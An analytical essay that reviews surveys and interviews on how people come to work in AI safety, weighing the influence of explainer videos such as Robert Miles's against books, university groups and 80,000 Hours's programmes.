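The published table does not include Robert Miles, any other video channel, or Wait But Why. Bergal introduces the table as a list of common answers and states no cut-off, but its lowest count is five. If five was the minimum, Miles could have had up to four mentions, or 1.2% of respondents. With four mentions in a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%.

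Of the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents at AI safety organisations in 2025, 1.2% would be about 13 people. This figure only illustrates scale, because the 329 respondents do not represent the field, but a channel could be missing from the table and still have been one of the main reasons that a dozen people were doing this work.

The minimum number of mentions also applies to each channel separately. If three channels had four mentions each, none would appear in the table, even though video would have 12 mentions in total, as many as Bostrom's writing. The answer "YouTube", without a channel name, would also be left out unless enough people gave it. The rows above the minimum add up to about 426 mentions, while 329 people with four choices each could have made up to 1,316. Most of the remaining answers were presumably personal, like Bergal's examples "my partner" and "inherent curiosity",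 but the rest could still include many mentions of rare sources.

A large effect is much harder to reconcile with the results. Video is very unlikely to have mattered as often as Yudkowsky's writing, because 37 people would have had to name it, spread over at least ten channels with no more than four mentions each, and few channels covered AI risk in those years.

The limit of four also makes respondents less likely to list a source that comes early and takes little time. Nadia, the invented student, had exactly four important sources, including Miles's videos. If she had also thought of her partner or an inspiring maths teacher, she would have had to drop something. A dozen videos from 2021 would be an obvious candidate, because they are harder to remember than a university group she attended every week for two years.

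Bergal warns that the team behind the table found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves, and that respondents may have had Open Philanthropy's grantees in mind because they knew who was asking. The results also mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that it is now more common to encounter AI safety directly. University groups and EA conferences may therefore account for a smaller share of the influences on today's newcomers, though the survey doesn't show what has replaced them.

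Overall, 60% of respondents put a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their top four. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this as "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field, to support its claim that AI safety would have grown much less without such projects. But some of those people were only fairly likely to enter the field, and they were naming what had been important to them, not what they would have done otherwise. In 2020 Open Philanthropy did ask respondents what they would have done without their top factors, but none of its four measures uses the answers.

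Before publishing the results, Open Philanthropy told 80,000 Hours that its work in 2020 to 2022 had helped a similar proportion of respondents as in the previous survey, and probably a larger number of people. This result is encouraging for 80,000 Hours as a whole but, like the EA Survey, does not separate one programme from another.

### Bergal's case for programmes and events

Bergal uses the surveys to argue that more people should work on field-building, and that courses, fellowships and events are a good choice for most of those who do. The argument against making content is that, although a few books, blogs and channels have been extremely influential, most people who produce something should expect it to reach hardly anyone. A workshop can help its participants without being exceptional. Bergal also speculates that meeting others at the same stage makes a career change feel like a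 real possibility to people for whom it had stayed abstract while they were reading online.

This advice is for someone deciding what to make. It applies less to a funder, who can wait until a channel has an audience and then pay for more of it. Bergal seems to agree, since the essay's list of things worth doing now starts with "more high-quality written or video content", especially for new audiences. The essay's list of influential content also includes Miles and the journalist Kelsey Piper, although neither has a row in the 2023 table. The team must be relying on rarer answers or on its many conversations with people in the field.

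The survey's free-text answers are confidential, so Bergal instead asked nine people doing work the essay describes as valuable to tell their stories. According to the essay, they were chosen partly to illustrate its argument. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the summaries. None of the nine mentions a video as a reason for entering the field.

Several started with something they read. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, got a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, got *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard. But neither mentions the book when asked what mattered most. Hobbhahn names people who already took the problem seriously, a personal grant, and MATS, without which "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist". Wu credits the students in Harvard's AI safety group, who kept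 pressing him to apply for things.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, is an exception. He ranks *The Precipice* second, after a university EA group, because it convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk. So content can be decisive in persuading someone who has already heard of the problem, as it was for Kidd, and explainer media might also work at that stage.

Two of the others were missing different things. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, believed at school that human-level AI was coming and that it mattered how it went, but did not know that anyone was working on it. He could have learned that from one good video. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, already thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it was far off. Kaufman says he probably needed to be among clever people who planned careers in AI safety, and a video is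 a poor substitute for that.

Aric Floyd, the presenter of AI in Context, did not come to the subject through a video either. Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk, persuaded him. The organisers spent so much on each participant that it seemed a sign that his own involvement was worth having, a sign that a film for a mass audience does not give individual viewers.

Only a few of the nine estimate what would have happened otherwise. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient Giving, guesses that friends in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety led her to take it seriously about six months sooner, which led to a summer fellowship. If a typical video has the same effect, it leads some people to start their careers in AI safety months earlier.

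### Objections from readers

One commenter on the EA Forum copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* was pleased to see a large funder rely on anecdotes, and recalled that ten years earlier this would have been almost unacceptable in a movement that prized randomised trials. That reliance is also the main weakness of the evidence. Nobody randomly assigned students to join a university group or not, and the nine stories cannot make up for that. They are more useful for showing how a workshop or book might change a career than for estimating how often that happens.

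Readers on LessWrong worried that field-building, by making AI seem important and exciting, would lead some newcomers to work on making it more powerful. One commenter replied that, by MATS's figures, 49% of its alumni were employed or interning in AI safety, 29% were researching it independently and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. Another, apparently from MATS, gave a much less favourable ratio of eight safety jobs to every capabilities job. Both figures describe people whom MATS had selected and trained for months, whereas video audiences are much less selected. The surveys could not detect this kind of harm, because Open Philanthropy invited people whose work it already valued.

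Another reader asked whether the essay accounted for what people give up when they change careers. Someone with ten years' experience in public health may do less good after moving to AI safety, but a survey of influences counts the move in favour of whatever prompted it. This matters less for explainer media than for most field-building, since many viewers are students with no career to leave. It would matter more for a channel that tried to persuade doctors or civil servants to change fields.

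## 80,000 Hours' surveys of its own users

80,000 Hours, a careers service, has asked its own users which of its programmes mattered. Neither the EA Survey nor Open Philanthropy's surveys show this. 80,000 Hours has also tried to estimate how many careers it changed. Many respondents, especially in the early years, were not heading for AI safety.

### Counting changed plans in 2014

In January 2014, 80,000 Hours promoted a survey through its blog, social media and emails, and 206 people replied within a month. The main question was "Has engaging with 80,000 Hours caused you to significantly change your career plans?", with a request to be "brutally honest". Sixty-six people said yes. They also wrote down their plans before and after engaging with 80,000 Hours, and a member of staff judged which answers counted.

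To count, people had to have changed their confidence in a cause, mission or next step by at least 20 percentage points and credit 80,000 Hours for the change, and their story had to be plausible. In the organisation's example, someone who thinks they have a 55% chance of going to medical school reads an article and raises that estimate to 75%. That person would count even if they hadn't acted on it yet. 80,000 Hours counted 63 people, though the same post also gives the total as 64 and 65. Of these, 28 had already taken significant steps, such as starting the new job.

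About a third of the changes (22 people, or 37% according to 80,000 Hours) came from online reading alone. This pleased the staff, who had worried that changing someone's career might require a conversation. However, the other named options were coaching, events and people met through 80,000 Hours, so someone who had also spent a year talking to a friend about careers might not have thought to add that.

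Users had mostly read career advice, and few of the resulting plan changes involved AI. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) examined a random sample of 20 plan changes from all available sources. Twelve people had become more likely to "earn to give" (take a well-paid job in order to donate), and only three had become more likely to work on reducing existential risk.

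Peter Singer's TED talk, a free video, led about ten more of the 2014 survey's respondents to discover 80,000 Hours in the six months when it came out. People who had found effective altruism through the talk often said they became fully involved after following a link to 80,000 Hours or a similar organisation.

### Deciding who deserves the credit

By May 2014, 80,000 Hours had a list of 107 changes, including 58 from the survey and others from its coaching records and staff members' own knowledge. Staff wrote up ten randomly chosen cases and sent each account to the person concerned for correction. This is a good way to catch factual errors, but it won't catch people's own misjudgements about what they would have done otherwise. 80,000 Hours thought it had probably overstated its influence, partly because about a quarter of the 107 knew its staff personally. It hoped eventually to run a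 randomised trial comparing similar people who did and didn't get a coaching call.

80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) reports that 85 of 217 respondents to the next annual survey said their plans had changed significantly. Staff removed 13 they had already counted the year before and 18 who did not meet the criteria, leaving 54.

80,000 Hours later dropped the 20-point rule. According to its *New definition of a significant plan change*, the rule was hard to apply and "confused causation with attribution". The new definition depended on whether people believed their impact had increased, so it still relied on their own judgement of what 80,000 Hours had done for them.

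Staff also began to score the changes at 0.1, 1 or 10. In 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016), a typical change scored 1 was a pledge to give part of one's income to charity, while a change scored 0.1 might be a move to a job that taught better skills but had no obvious link to a pressing problem. One change scored 10 counted as much as a hundred scored 0.1, so the total depends heavily on a few high-scoring changes and on whether staff scored them correctly.

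*Why donate to 80,000 Hours*, an EA Forum post, gives the most specific early figure for AI safety. In 2015–2016, 80,000 Hours found 46 people who wanted to do AI safety research, worried about existential risk, had studied a relevant quantitative subject, and had switched towards this path because of 80,000 Hours. A reader asked how senior they were, since they could have been anyone from undergraduates to professors. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 46 had only read articles, or how many later got a job in the field.

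By 2020, 80,000 Hours had added 11 "top plan changes", after re-examining and withdrawing one earlier case, and 188 "criteria-based plan changes", which had to meet a fixed set of conditions. It concluded that it had produced fewer changes in either 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, despite a bigger budget. Its best guess was that rapid growth up to 2017 had reached a new audience that included many people who were ready to change their plans. If that is right, the first good channel to reach an audience may get results that later channels cannot repeat.

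The top cases came from in-depth case studies, and staff followed some of these people for years. Brenton Mayer, who was responsible for impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022, described the problems with this method on the EA Forum. In most cases, staff asked people directly how much 80,000 Hours had helped them, which encourages polite answers. The ratings took hundreds of hours, and raters often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings of the same case. Outsiders can't check the ratings, because the cases are confidential.

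### The 2022 user survey

80,000 Hours opened its 2022 survey to anyone who had ever interacted with the organisation, and asked to hear about its influence "for good and for bad". 61% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as the most influential EA resource for their careers. Only 7% chose the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences.

Referral bias tends to inflate an organisation's influence in surveys of its own users, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 80,000 Hours and Robert Miles had each been the main influence on 100 careers. A questionnaire in the 80,000 Hours newsletter might reach 50 of the people influenced mainly by 80,000 Hours, but only five of those influenced mainly by Miles. 80,000 Hours would then get 91% of the answers, although the true split was even.

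The way 80,000 Hours distributed the survey made this more likely. Besides promoting it three times in the newsletter and twice on the podcast, staff emailed everyone they had advised, people they had already recorded as changing their plans, and people who had told them that 80,000 Hours helped them get a particular job. They also wrote to applicants they had turned down for advice and people who had sent negative feedback, which should have reduced the bias a little. 80,000 Hours had given grateful users another reason to reply by explaining in an earlier appeal that staff and donors needed their stories to decide which programmes to continue.

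In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, which covered influences from about the same years, only 20% of respondents put 80,000 Hours in their top four. The user survey's figure was three times as high, at 61%, even though each person could name only one resource, which should have lowered it. Some of the gap exists because the user survey asked only about EA resources, while Open Philanthropy's respondents could name a partner or a teacher. Most of the rest probably comes from who received the questionnaire.

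The survey is more informative about what happened to people's careers. Although 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, it counted only 266 of them as criteria-based plan changes. Each of the 266 had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. If every estimate were 30% and accurate, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. Staff thought that 19 of the changes were especially impressive and another 69 moderately so.

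A person can pass this test for several sources. Nadia might say there was a 70% chance that she would be working at the bank if she had never spoken to an adviser, and a 40% chance if she had never seen Miles's videos. If 80,000 Hours and Miles both surveyed her, each could count her career as changed. Both could be right, because she may have needed the videos to care about the problem and the call to act on it. Adding up different organisations' totals would therefore count some people twice.

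People with criteria-based changes most often named the website as the most important programme. More than a quarter of those who discovered 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 mentioned its 2017 career guide, even though staff had stopped updating it in 2019. This is decent evidence that free written material can contribute to a change of job, at least for people who are already looking for career advice. However, the 266 worked on many problems, and 80,000 Hours did not publish a separate count for AI safety.

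### What 80,000 Hours measured from 2023 to mid-2025

In its review of this period, 80,000 Hours reported no user survey and relied on the EA Survey for evidence of its influence. Its own 2024 figures for each programme mostly measured use.

| Programme | Main results for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Website | 6.6 million visits and 157,000 hours of reading |
| Podcast | 375,000 hours of listening and watching |
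| Advising | 1,317 calls, with an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7 |
| Job board | 142 people known to have found a job or other opportunity |
| Headhunting | 129 searches for employers |

80,000 Hours could count placements for the job board because people use it just before they get a job. It also reported 15 cases in the first half of 2025 in which headhunting had filled a role that would probably have stayed empty otherwise. People may read an article or listen to a podcast years before they get a job, so the review gives only the time they spent on articles and podcasts. A funder who compared the programmes by known placements would undervalue the website, which users called the most important programme in 2022.

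80,000 Hours had not yet decided how to measure its new video programme, although one of the programme's aims was to cause career changes. It said that people had already spent more than twice as many hours with its content in 2025 as in all of 2024, mainly because of video. But those hours may not be equally valuable across platforms, since staff suspected that people who watched the podcast on YouTube were less engaged than those who listened elsewhere.

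### Advertisements and sponsored videos

80,000 Hours used an estimate of who its users were to guide its marketing, among other things. In 2022 it spent $2.65 million on marketing, up from about $120,000 the year before. This included $910,000 for sponsored mentions by creators, mostly on YouTube, and about $1 million for free books. The number of new newsletter subscribers rose from 30,000 to 167,000, at about $18 for each additional subscriber. One of the sponsorships brought in around 18,000 subscribers.

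These subscribers showed early signs of being less interested in the advice than people who had found 80,000 Hours in other ways. The head of marketing said this was true on almost every measure. A small advertising experiment in 2017 had also shown how much the result depends on the question asked. Eighteen months after the advertisements ran, 70 people who had discovered 80,000 Hours through them said that their career plans had changed "in any way" as a result of using it. However, 80,000 Hours was sure of only one who had switched to a career it was especially excited about.

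Between 2023 and mid-2025, the organisation spent another $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships. An internal impact analysis then suggested that its ads were not attracting "particularly promising users as cost effectively as we would like". The organisation cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and shifted towards unpaid promotion, starting with video.

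80,000 Hours published only that conclusion, without the cost of finding a promising user, an explanation of how it had decided who was promising, or separate results for advertisements and sponsorships. Staff had found that people take about two years on average to change careers after first hearing of 80,000 Hours, so many of the people it reached in 2024 would not have had time to do so. The analysis probably relied partly on earlier signs of interest, such as applying for advice, and people who are slower to act would look worse on those measures.

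The decision is weak evidence about explainers, because sponsored mentions work differently. When Tom Scott, who made popular videos about science and language, mentioned 80,000 Hours as a sponsor, viewers learned that a free careers service existed. They had come for a video about something else and heard no long argument about AI. An explainer such as the 34-minute film that launched AI in Context is entirely about AI risk, and anyone who finishes it has shown some interest in the subject. ControlAI's collaborations fall somewhere in between, since a creator can devote a whole video to AI risk but the audience subscribed for other reasons.

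The costs also differ. A sponsor pays again for each new audience, whereas 80,000 Hours (2026) says that an extra viewer of its own videos costs it almost nothing. An explainer can therefore be worth its cost even if many viewers never change careers, provided that some do. Views and subscriber counts can still be misleading measures of an explainer's success. In its marketing, 80,000 Hours bought a great many subscribers before deciding that too few of them were the people it wanted.

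### Results for AI safety since 2025

The latest review in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* covers the second half of 2025. Neither it nor the previous review includes user-survey results that compare the website, podcast, advising and video, or that report separately on people who moved into AI safety. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours said that over 3,000 people had reported significantly changing their plans because of it. An older 80,000 Hours job advertisement already gave the total as "more than 3,000", so the figure does not show how many of the changes are recent.

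80,000 Hours has also surveyed employers. Its *Half-year update* says it learned of about 181 new placements from its job board by surveying 91 organisations. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. Employers have less reason than grateful users to flatter 80,000 Hours, and they may have application records to check. But they are unlikely to know whether a video first made an applicant worried about AI. The placements also included fellowships and volunteering, not only jobs.

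The headhunting figures are closer to AI safety, because the service now works for organisations trying to make advanced AI go well. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* (De Santis, August 2026) reports that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. About half of the people eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database of more than 16,000 candidates. Some of them may have read the website or listened to the podcast without leaving their details, and 80,000 Hours could not have emailed those people a survey.

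## Small surveys about AI risk itself

A few smaller surveys cover AI risk directly, rather than through effective altruism or a careers service. Some reached people who already wanted to work on AI safety, while others reached machine-learning researchers. Most of the researchers had no such plans, and an explainer would have to persuade people like them.

### A career survey and Robert Miles's viewers

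In early 2021, AI Safety Support, a small organisation that helped people enter the field, asked anyone interested in AI safety about their current situation, what information they lacked, what would help them, and why they were not working on AI safety. The form also invited them to write a wish list. People asked for reading lists, a place that advertised jobs, and a more experienced researcher to work with. One answer was "Not needing a day job." Another was a request for good resources to explain AI safety to people who know less about AI.

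*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* later compared the answers of academics and people in industry. Academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. The groups were small, from 27 to 89 people depending on the question. The analysis originally described the respondents as people AI Safety Support had worked with before, but the survey's organiser replied in a comment that most of them were not, because the organisation had spread the link as widely as it could. The organiser added that about half had come from Robert Miles's audience.

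That estimate is based on the timing of the responses. Presumably they jumped when Miles shared the link, and the organiser attributed the increase to him. That method would count someone who came from a newsletter in the same few days as one of his viewers, and would miss a regular viewer who got the link from a friend a month later. Using separate links for each source, as the EA Survey does, would have given a more reliable estimate.

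Even an exact figure would only show how people got the survey link, not how they came to care about AI. A student who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, decided to work on the problem, and then subscribed to Miles because hardly anyone else made videos about it would be counted in the half of the sample that came through Miles. The published questions are about what people needed next, so they can't be used to distinguish that student from someone who got the whole idea from Miles.

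The figure does show that some of his viewers wanted careers in AI safety enough to fill in a form about the obstacles. At least 120 people answered one of the questions, so his half would be around 60, at a time when the whole field probably had a few hundred people. But nobody knows how many viewers saw the link and ignored it, or how many of the 60 got a job in the field.

If AI Safety Support had also asked where people first heard of AI risk, referral bias would have distorted the answers. In the 2024 EA Survey, 35% of the people sent by 80,000 Hours named it. If the same percentage of Miles's viewers had named him, he would have received at least 17% of all the answers, nearly ten times video's share in the EA Survey.

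The organiser also recalled that many respondents wanted help that already existed, but didn't know about it. The organiser could not remember the proportion, but guessed it was between 20% and 70%. Even if it was only 20%, a channel with an interested audience might do more good by linking to a course or an adviser than by explaining the problem again.

### Apart Research's survey on first exposure

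In 2022, Apart Research, an AI safety nonprofit, designed a much more relevant questionnaire. It asked people how they were first exposed to AI safety, what they thought of it then, and which arguments convinced them now. Those answers would distinguish first hearing about the risk from coming to take it seriously. Nadia could have credited Wait But Why with introducing her to the risk and Miles with convincing her to take it seriously.

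The form took five to ten minutes and was for people in the effective altruism and rationality communities, whether or not they thought AI safety was important. So this was again not a sample of people who work on AI safety, although some respondents probably worked on it.

The question about first exposure was harder to answer than it looks. One person opened an early version of the survey and gave up, partly because they had learned about AI safety gradually and had no idea when they first came across it. People like this either drop out or guess. Someone who changed their mind after one memorable film can answer more easily, so a survey of this kind will tend to favour single, striking sources over years of forum posts and conversations, which would overstate the influence of explainer media.

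The early version also asked respondents for the total number of books, articles, blogs, forum posts, documentaries, films and podcasts on the subject that they had read, watched or listened to. Critics pointed out that this counted a forum post the same as a book. The total also wouldn't have shown whether people had been reading or watching. Apart Research rewrote the question, along with several others.

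The organisation had hoped for about 100 responses, and the form promised to publish the results on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. In a later comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, it mentioned an in-depth survey with 70 respondents, which it summed up as "what converted you", and offered to share the results privately. The questionnaire's purpose and number of respondents are public, but the answers on first contact do not seem to be. A funder should probably ask for them, because few other surveys have put both questions to the same people.

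### Interviews with machine-learning researchers

Everyone in those two surveys was interested enough in AI safety to answer a questionnaire about it. Researchers who want to find out who has never heard of the problem, or has heard of it and was not concerned, must survey people who did not volunteer because of the topic.

Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, recruited researchers to interview by emailing people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The email did not mention risks from advanced AI. Gates talked to 86 researchers over Zoom in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. About 76% had heard of AI safety. About 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, though not all of them could have defined it. In the final set of 97 interviews, five of them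 with people whom others had recommended, 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Well over half of a group of active machine-learning researchers interviewed in early 2022 did not recognise the term "alignment", which Miles had been explaining on YouTube for years. But the interviews predate ChatGPT, and researchers are much more likely to have heard of alignment now.

Gates did not count where people had heard of alignment. When asked after a talk on the results, Gates said that some had seen it on Twitter or had a colleague working on it, and that people at OpenAI and DeepMind knew about it, while people at start-ups or working on applications were less likely to. Working researchers may therefore learn about alignment through their workplace in much the way that students learn about it through videos.

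People who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to want to work on it. Among the roughly 50 people who gave a clear answer, 36% of those who knew the term were interested or already doing such work, compared with 27% of those who did not, a difference of two or three people. The gap was much larger for "AI safety" (37% compared with 10%), but only about ten of the people who answered had never heard that term. The interviewer tended not to ask people who had dismissed the arguments, so the true level of interest was probably lower.

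Nearly everyone who was interested said they would need to learn more first, or need a specific research question or some incentive. An introductory video can help people learn more, but it is much less useful to a PhD student who needs a project a supervisor will accept.

The interviews also tested persuasion, although without a comparison group. Gates set out the arguments and often debated them with the researchers. Five to six months later, 82 of the researchers answered a short email. Of these, 42 (51%) said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

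This looks impressive for a single hour with a stranger, but a "lasting effect" does not mean agreement. Of the people who had called the alignment argument valid during the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of everyone else. Some of the sceptics may have been persuaded later, and others may have enjoyed the argument or left with better objections. The answers about new actions were more intuitive, since nine of the 12 people who said yes had found the argument valid.

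A video is cheaper than an hour of a researcher's time and reaches far more people, but it can't answer a viewer's objections. It would be unwise to assume that 15% of its viewers will do anything new at work.

### Tests of essays and talks

After the interviews, Gates and fellow researcher Collin Burns tested introductory materials on 28 machine-learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, ranked first, and the recording of Gates's talk ranked second. According to Field's summary in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the researchers preferred material aimed at a machine-learning audience, which tended to be more technical and less philosophical.

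The talk is the closest thing in the test to an explainer video. Its first 23 minutes introduce recent progress in AI and the case for existential risk, and Gates recommends them for people who are new to the subject. Its high ranking suggests that experts don't mind being told about AI risk in a video if it treats them as experts. But Gates also ran the test, which may have led participants to rate the talk more kindly, and with 28 people the exact order means little. Participants were also only rating the material, and people can like a talk without changing jobs because of it.

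Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, came to a similar view after talking to more than 100 academics. He found that papers with some standing among academics made good starting points, and that it was better to explain than to try to convince. Less experienced academics were more sympathetic, which is mildly encouraging for anyone whose audience is students.

An older test, *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) on Scott Alexander's blog, compared several essays on AI risk and followed up a month later. One essay came from Wait But Why, one of the explainers that AI safety workers do mention. Alexander thought it did well enough that people "might as well just send" it to others, but admitted that he might be reading too much into noise. Some readers said that one of the other essays had repelled them, and the first commenter thought the effects were fairly minor. The blog's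 readers were also unusually likely to have seen the argument already, so the essay had less room to change their minds than newcomers' minds.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field also tested reading material, as part of a wider survey of what AI experts know and believe about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Fewer than a dozen were AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the project.

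In the detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the concept of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would use many of the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the share may have been much higher. These results do not support the best-known finding, stated in the abstract, that only 21% had heard of it.

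| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser) | 8% | 77% |

Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. People can pick up this idea from a cartoon or a film without learning what researchers call it, so tests of terminology will tend to understate what popular explainers have taught them.

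Experts who knew more about these concepts were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, in which case explainers might reduce it. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The relationship was also weak. For instrumental convergence the correlation was -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

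The reading test avoids this problem because it randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, wrote one about alignment, and two others warned about dangerous technology in more dramatic terms. The fourth was a news article from *WIRED* that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages did not differ clearly in their effects. Russell's passage was the best received.

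This is some evidence that a few minutes of good explanation won't change an expert's mind, but it is weaker evidence about explainer media. Only 87 people got past the reading, so each passage had about 22 readers, and none of them spent as long on it as a viewer spends on a 34-minute film. Average opinion is also the wrong measure for recruitment. If a video led one viewer in 500 to change career and had no effect on the rest, the average would barely move, but a funder might still consider the video a success.

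Results like these also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a much larger survey, in which over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% gave existential risk as their main worry. The two results are compatible, since people can agree that a danger deserves concern while worrying more about something else. The second is probably the better guide to career choice, because few people will leave a research post over a risk that doesn't come to mind when they are asked about their worries.

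### Recent surveys of people in the field

A survey that asked AI safety workers how they first came across the subject would avoid most of these difficulties. Several recent surveys have reached suitable respondents, but their published results cover other topics.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports on a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, which covered their personalities and their views of the field. The researchers overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence and underestimated how much they valued a strong work ethic and people skills. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety polled people who planned to attend, mainly about timelines and priorities. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent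 disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. How respondents had come to their views was not one of the poll's main topics.

*Studying People to Study AI* surveyed experts in AI safety and ethics in August 2026. Its background questions covered research area, collaboration with other areas, education and years of experience. They did not cover how respondents first encountered the field, though a question about this would have fitted there and taken a few seconds to answer.

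Asking alignment researchers what first made them take AI risk seriously would be worthwhile even in a survey of this size. If six out of 125 named a video, the share would be about 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 10% if the sample were random. That range is too wide to compare Miles with Rational Animations, but a funder could still conclude that video had probably mattered to at least one researcher in 50, and probably not to as many as one in five.

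## Robert Miles's videos and the testimony about them

No one has yet asked alignment researchers that question, so the case that explainer videos lead to AI safety careers depends heavily on Robert Miles. About half of the respondents to the 2021 career survey seem to have come from his audience, and Bergal counts him among the influential creators. He has been making videos for about ten years, long enough for a student who saw an early one to finish a doctorate and get a job.

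The evidence for Miles's influence is weaker than his reputation suggests. Most of it is either a grantmaker's judgement or something an unnamed person said in conversation.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants

In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to people and projects working to reduce catastrophic risks, gave Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. A Transformative AI Fund has since replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

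The Long-Term Future Fund's report on that round, *April 2019* (2019), includes the goals from his application. He wanted to show "intelligent and technically-minded young people" that AI safety was a real research field, full of hard open problems, and that it was hiring. He also wanted to give people in the field something to share instead of technical documents that nobody would read. Finally, he wanted to make himself study the papers and textbooks so that he could become a technical researcher.

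Recruitment was an explicit aim from the beginning. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, approved of the aim and of how Miles pursued it. Miles presented alignment as a technical problem rather than a political cause, and he often talked to researchers about which ideas needed a better explanation. Habryka also thought Miles was the first skilled person in the existential-risk community to work on video full time.

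The only evidence about the audience is the number of views. Videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000, and his appearances on Computerphile often passed 100,000. Habryka doesn't mention any viewer who had gone into research, although the same report uses that kind of evidence to support a $28,000 grant for giving *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to maths olympiad contestants. Habryka wrote that a substantial number of the community's top people had come in through the novel. They included some of that round's grantees and grantmakers. Perhaps nobody had yet told Habryka a similar story about Miles, whose viewers had had less time to build careers.

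By the time the fund renewed the grant for $60,000 in September 2020, the average number of views had roughly quintupled. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), Habryka wrote that he would not be surprised if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the past year had discovered it through Miles's channel.

The figure is a guess. Habryka gives no count to support it and admits to "a lot of uncertainty" about how much engagement the views represent. The figure also depends on what counts as being introduced to a topic. If watching half a video is enough, a channel with 100,000 views per video could easily account for more than 15%, but a stricter definition might give a much smaller share.

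The figure also doesn't describe people who went on to work in AI safety. Few respondents, if any, probably mentioned Miles in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, but both results could be right if few of the people who discovered alignment through him made a career of it.

Habryka also considered how the grant might do harm, and thought there was at least a 5% chance that growing the field at that time would be bad. Rapid growth could make the field harder to coordinate, spread bad ideas, or bring in people without the background to contribute much. Habryka trusted Miles to change course if that happened.

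The fund's later opinion seems to have been favourable. Granted AI, a directory of grants, reproduces a list of the fund's "featured grants with outstanding outcomes". The list includes a one-year stipend for making videos and podcasts about AI safety and building a community to help newcomers. The description fits Miles, but the entry doesn't name the recipient or describe the outcomes.

### Researchers who have told their stories

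A researcher's own account should be better evidence than a funder's guess. One set of career interviews covers eleven people, nearly all AI safety researchers (Vael Gates asked not to be counted as one). None of the published summaries mentions Miles or any other video maker.

Most of those who name a starting point began with something they read. *Superintelligence* influenced Alex Turner, Stephen Casper and Scott Emmons, and three people named writing by 80,000 Hours. Ramana Kumar had been reading LessWrong since 2008. Justin Shovelain began reading about AI safety around 2003, long before Miles made a video about it.

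Only Ondrej Bajgar's story begins with an explainer. As a mathematics student, he read Tim Urban's essay on Wait But Why and became convinced that AI would be enormously important. He then taught himself machine learning, though not safety, and got a job at IBM Watson working on how computers understand text. He became worried only later, at the big AI conferences, where he saw the field moving quickly with little thought about long-term effects. After that he joined a research programme at Oxford and began a doctorate. A survey could truthfully record Urban's essay as his first contact, but the essay initially led him into ordinary AI research.

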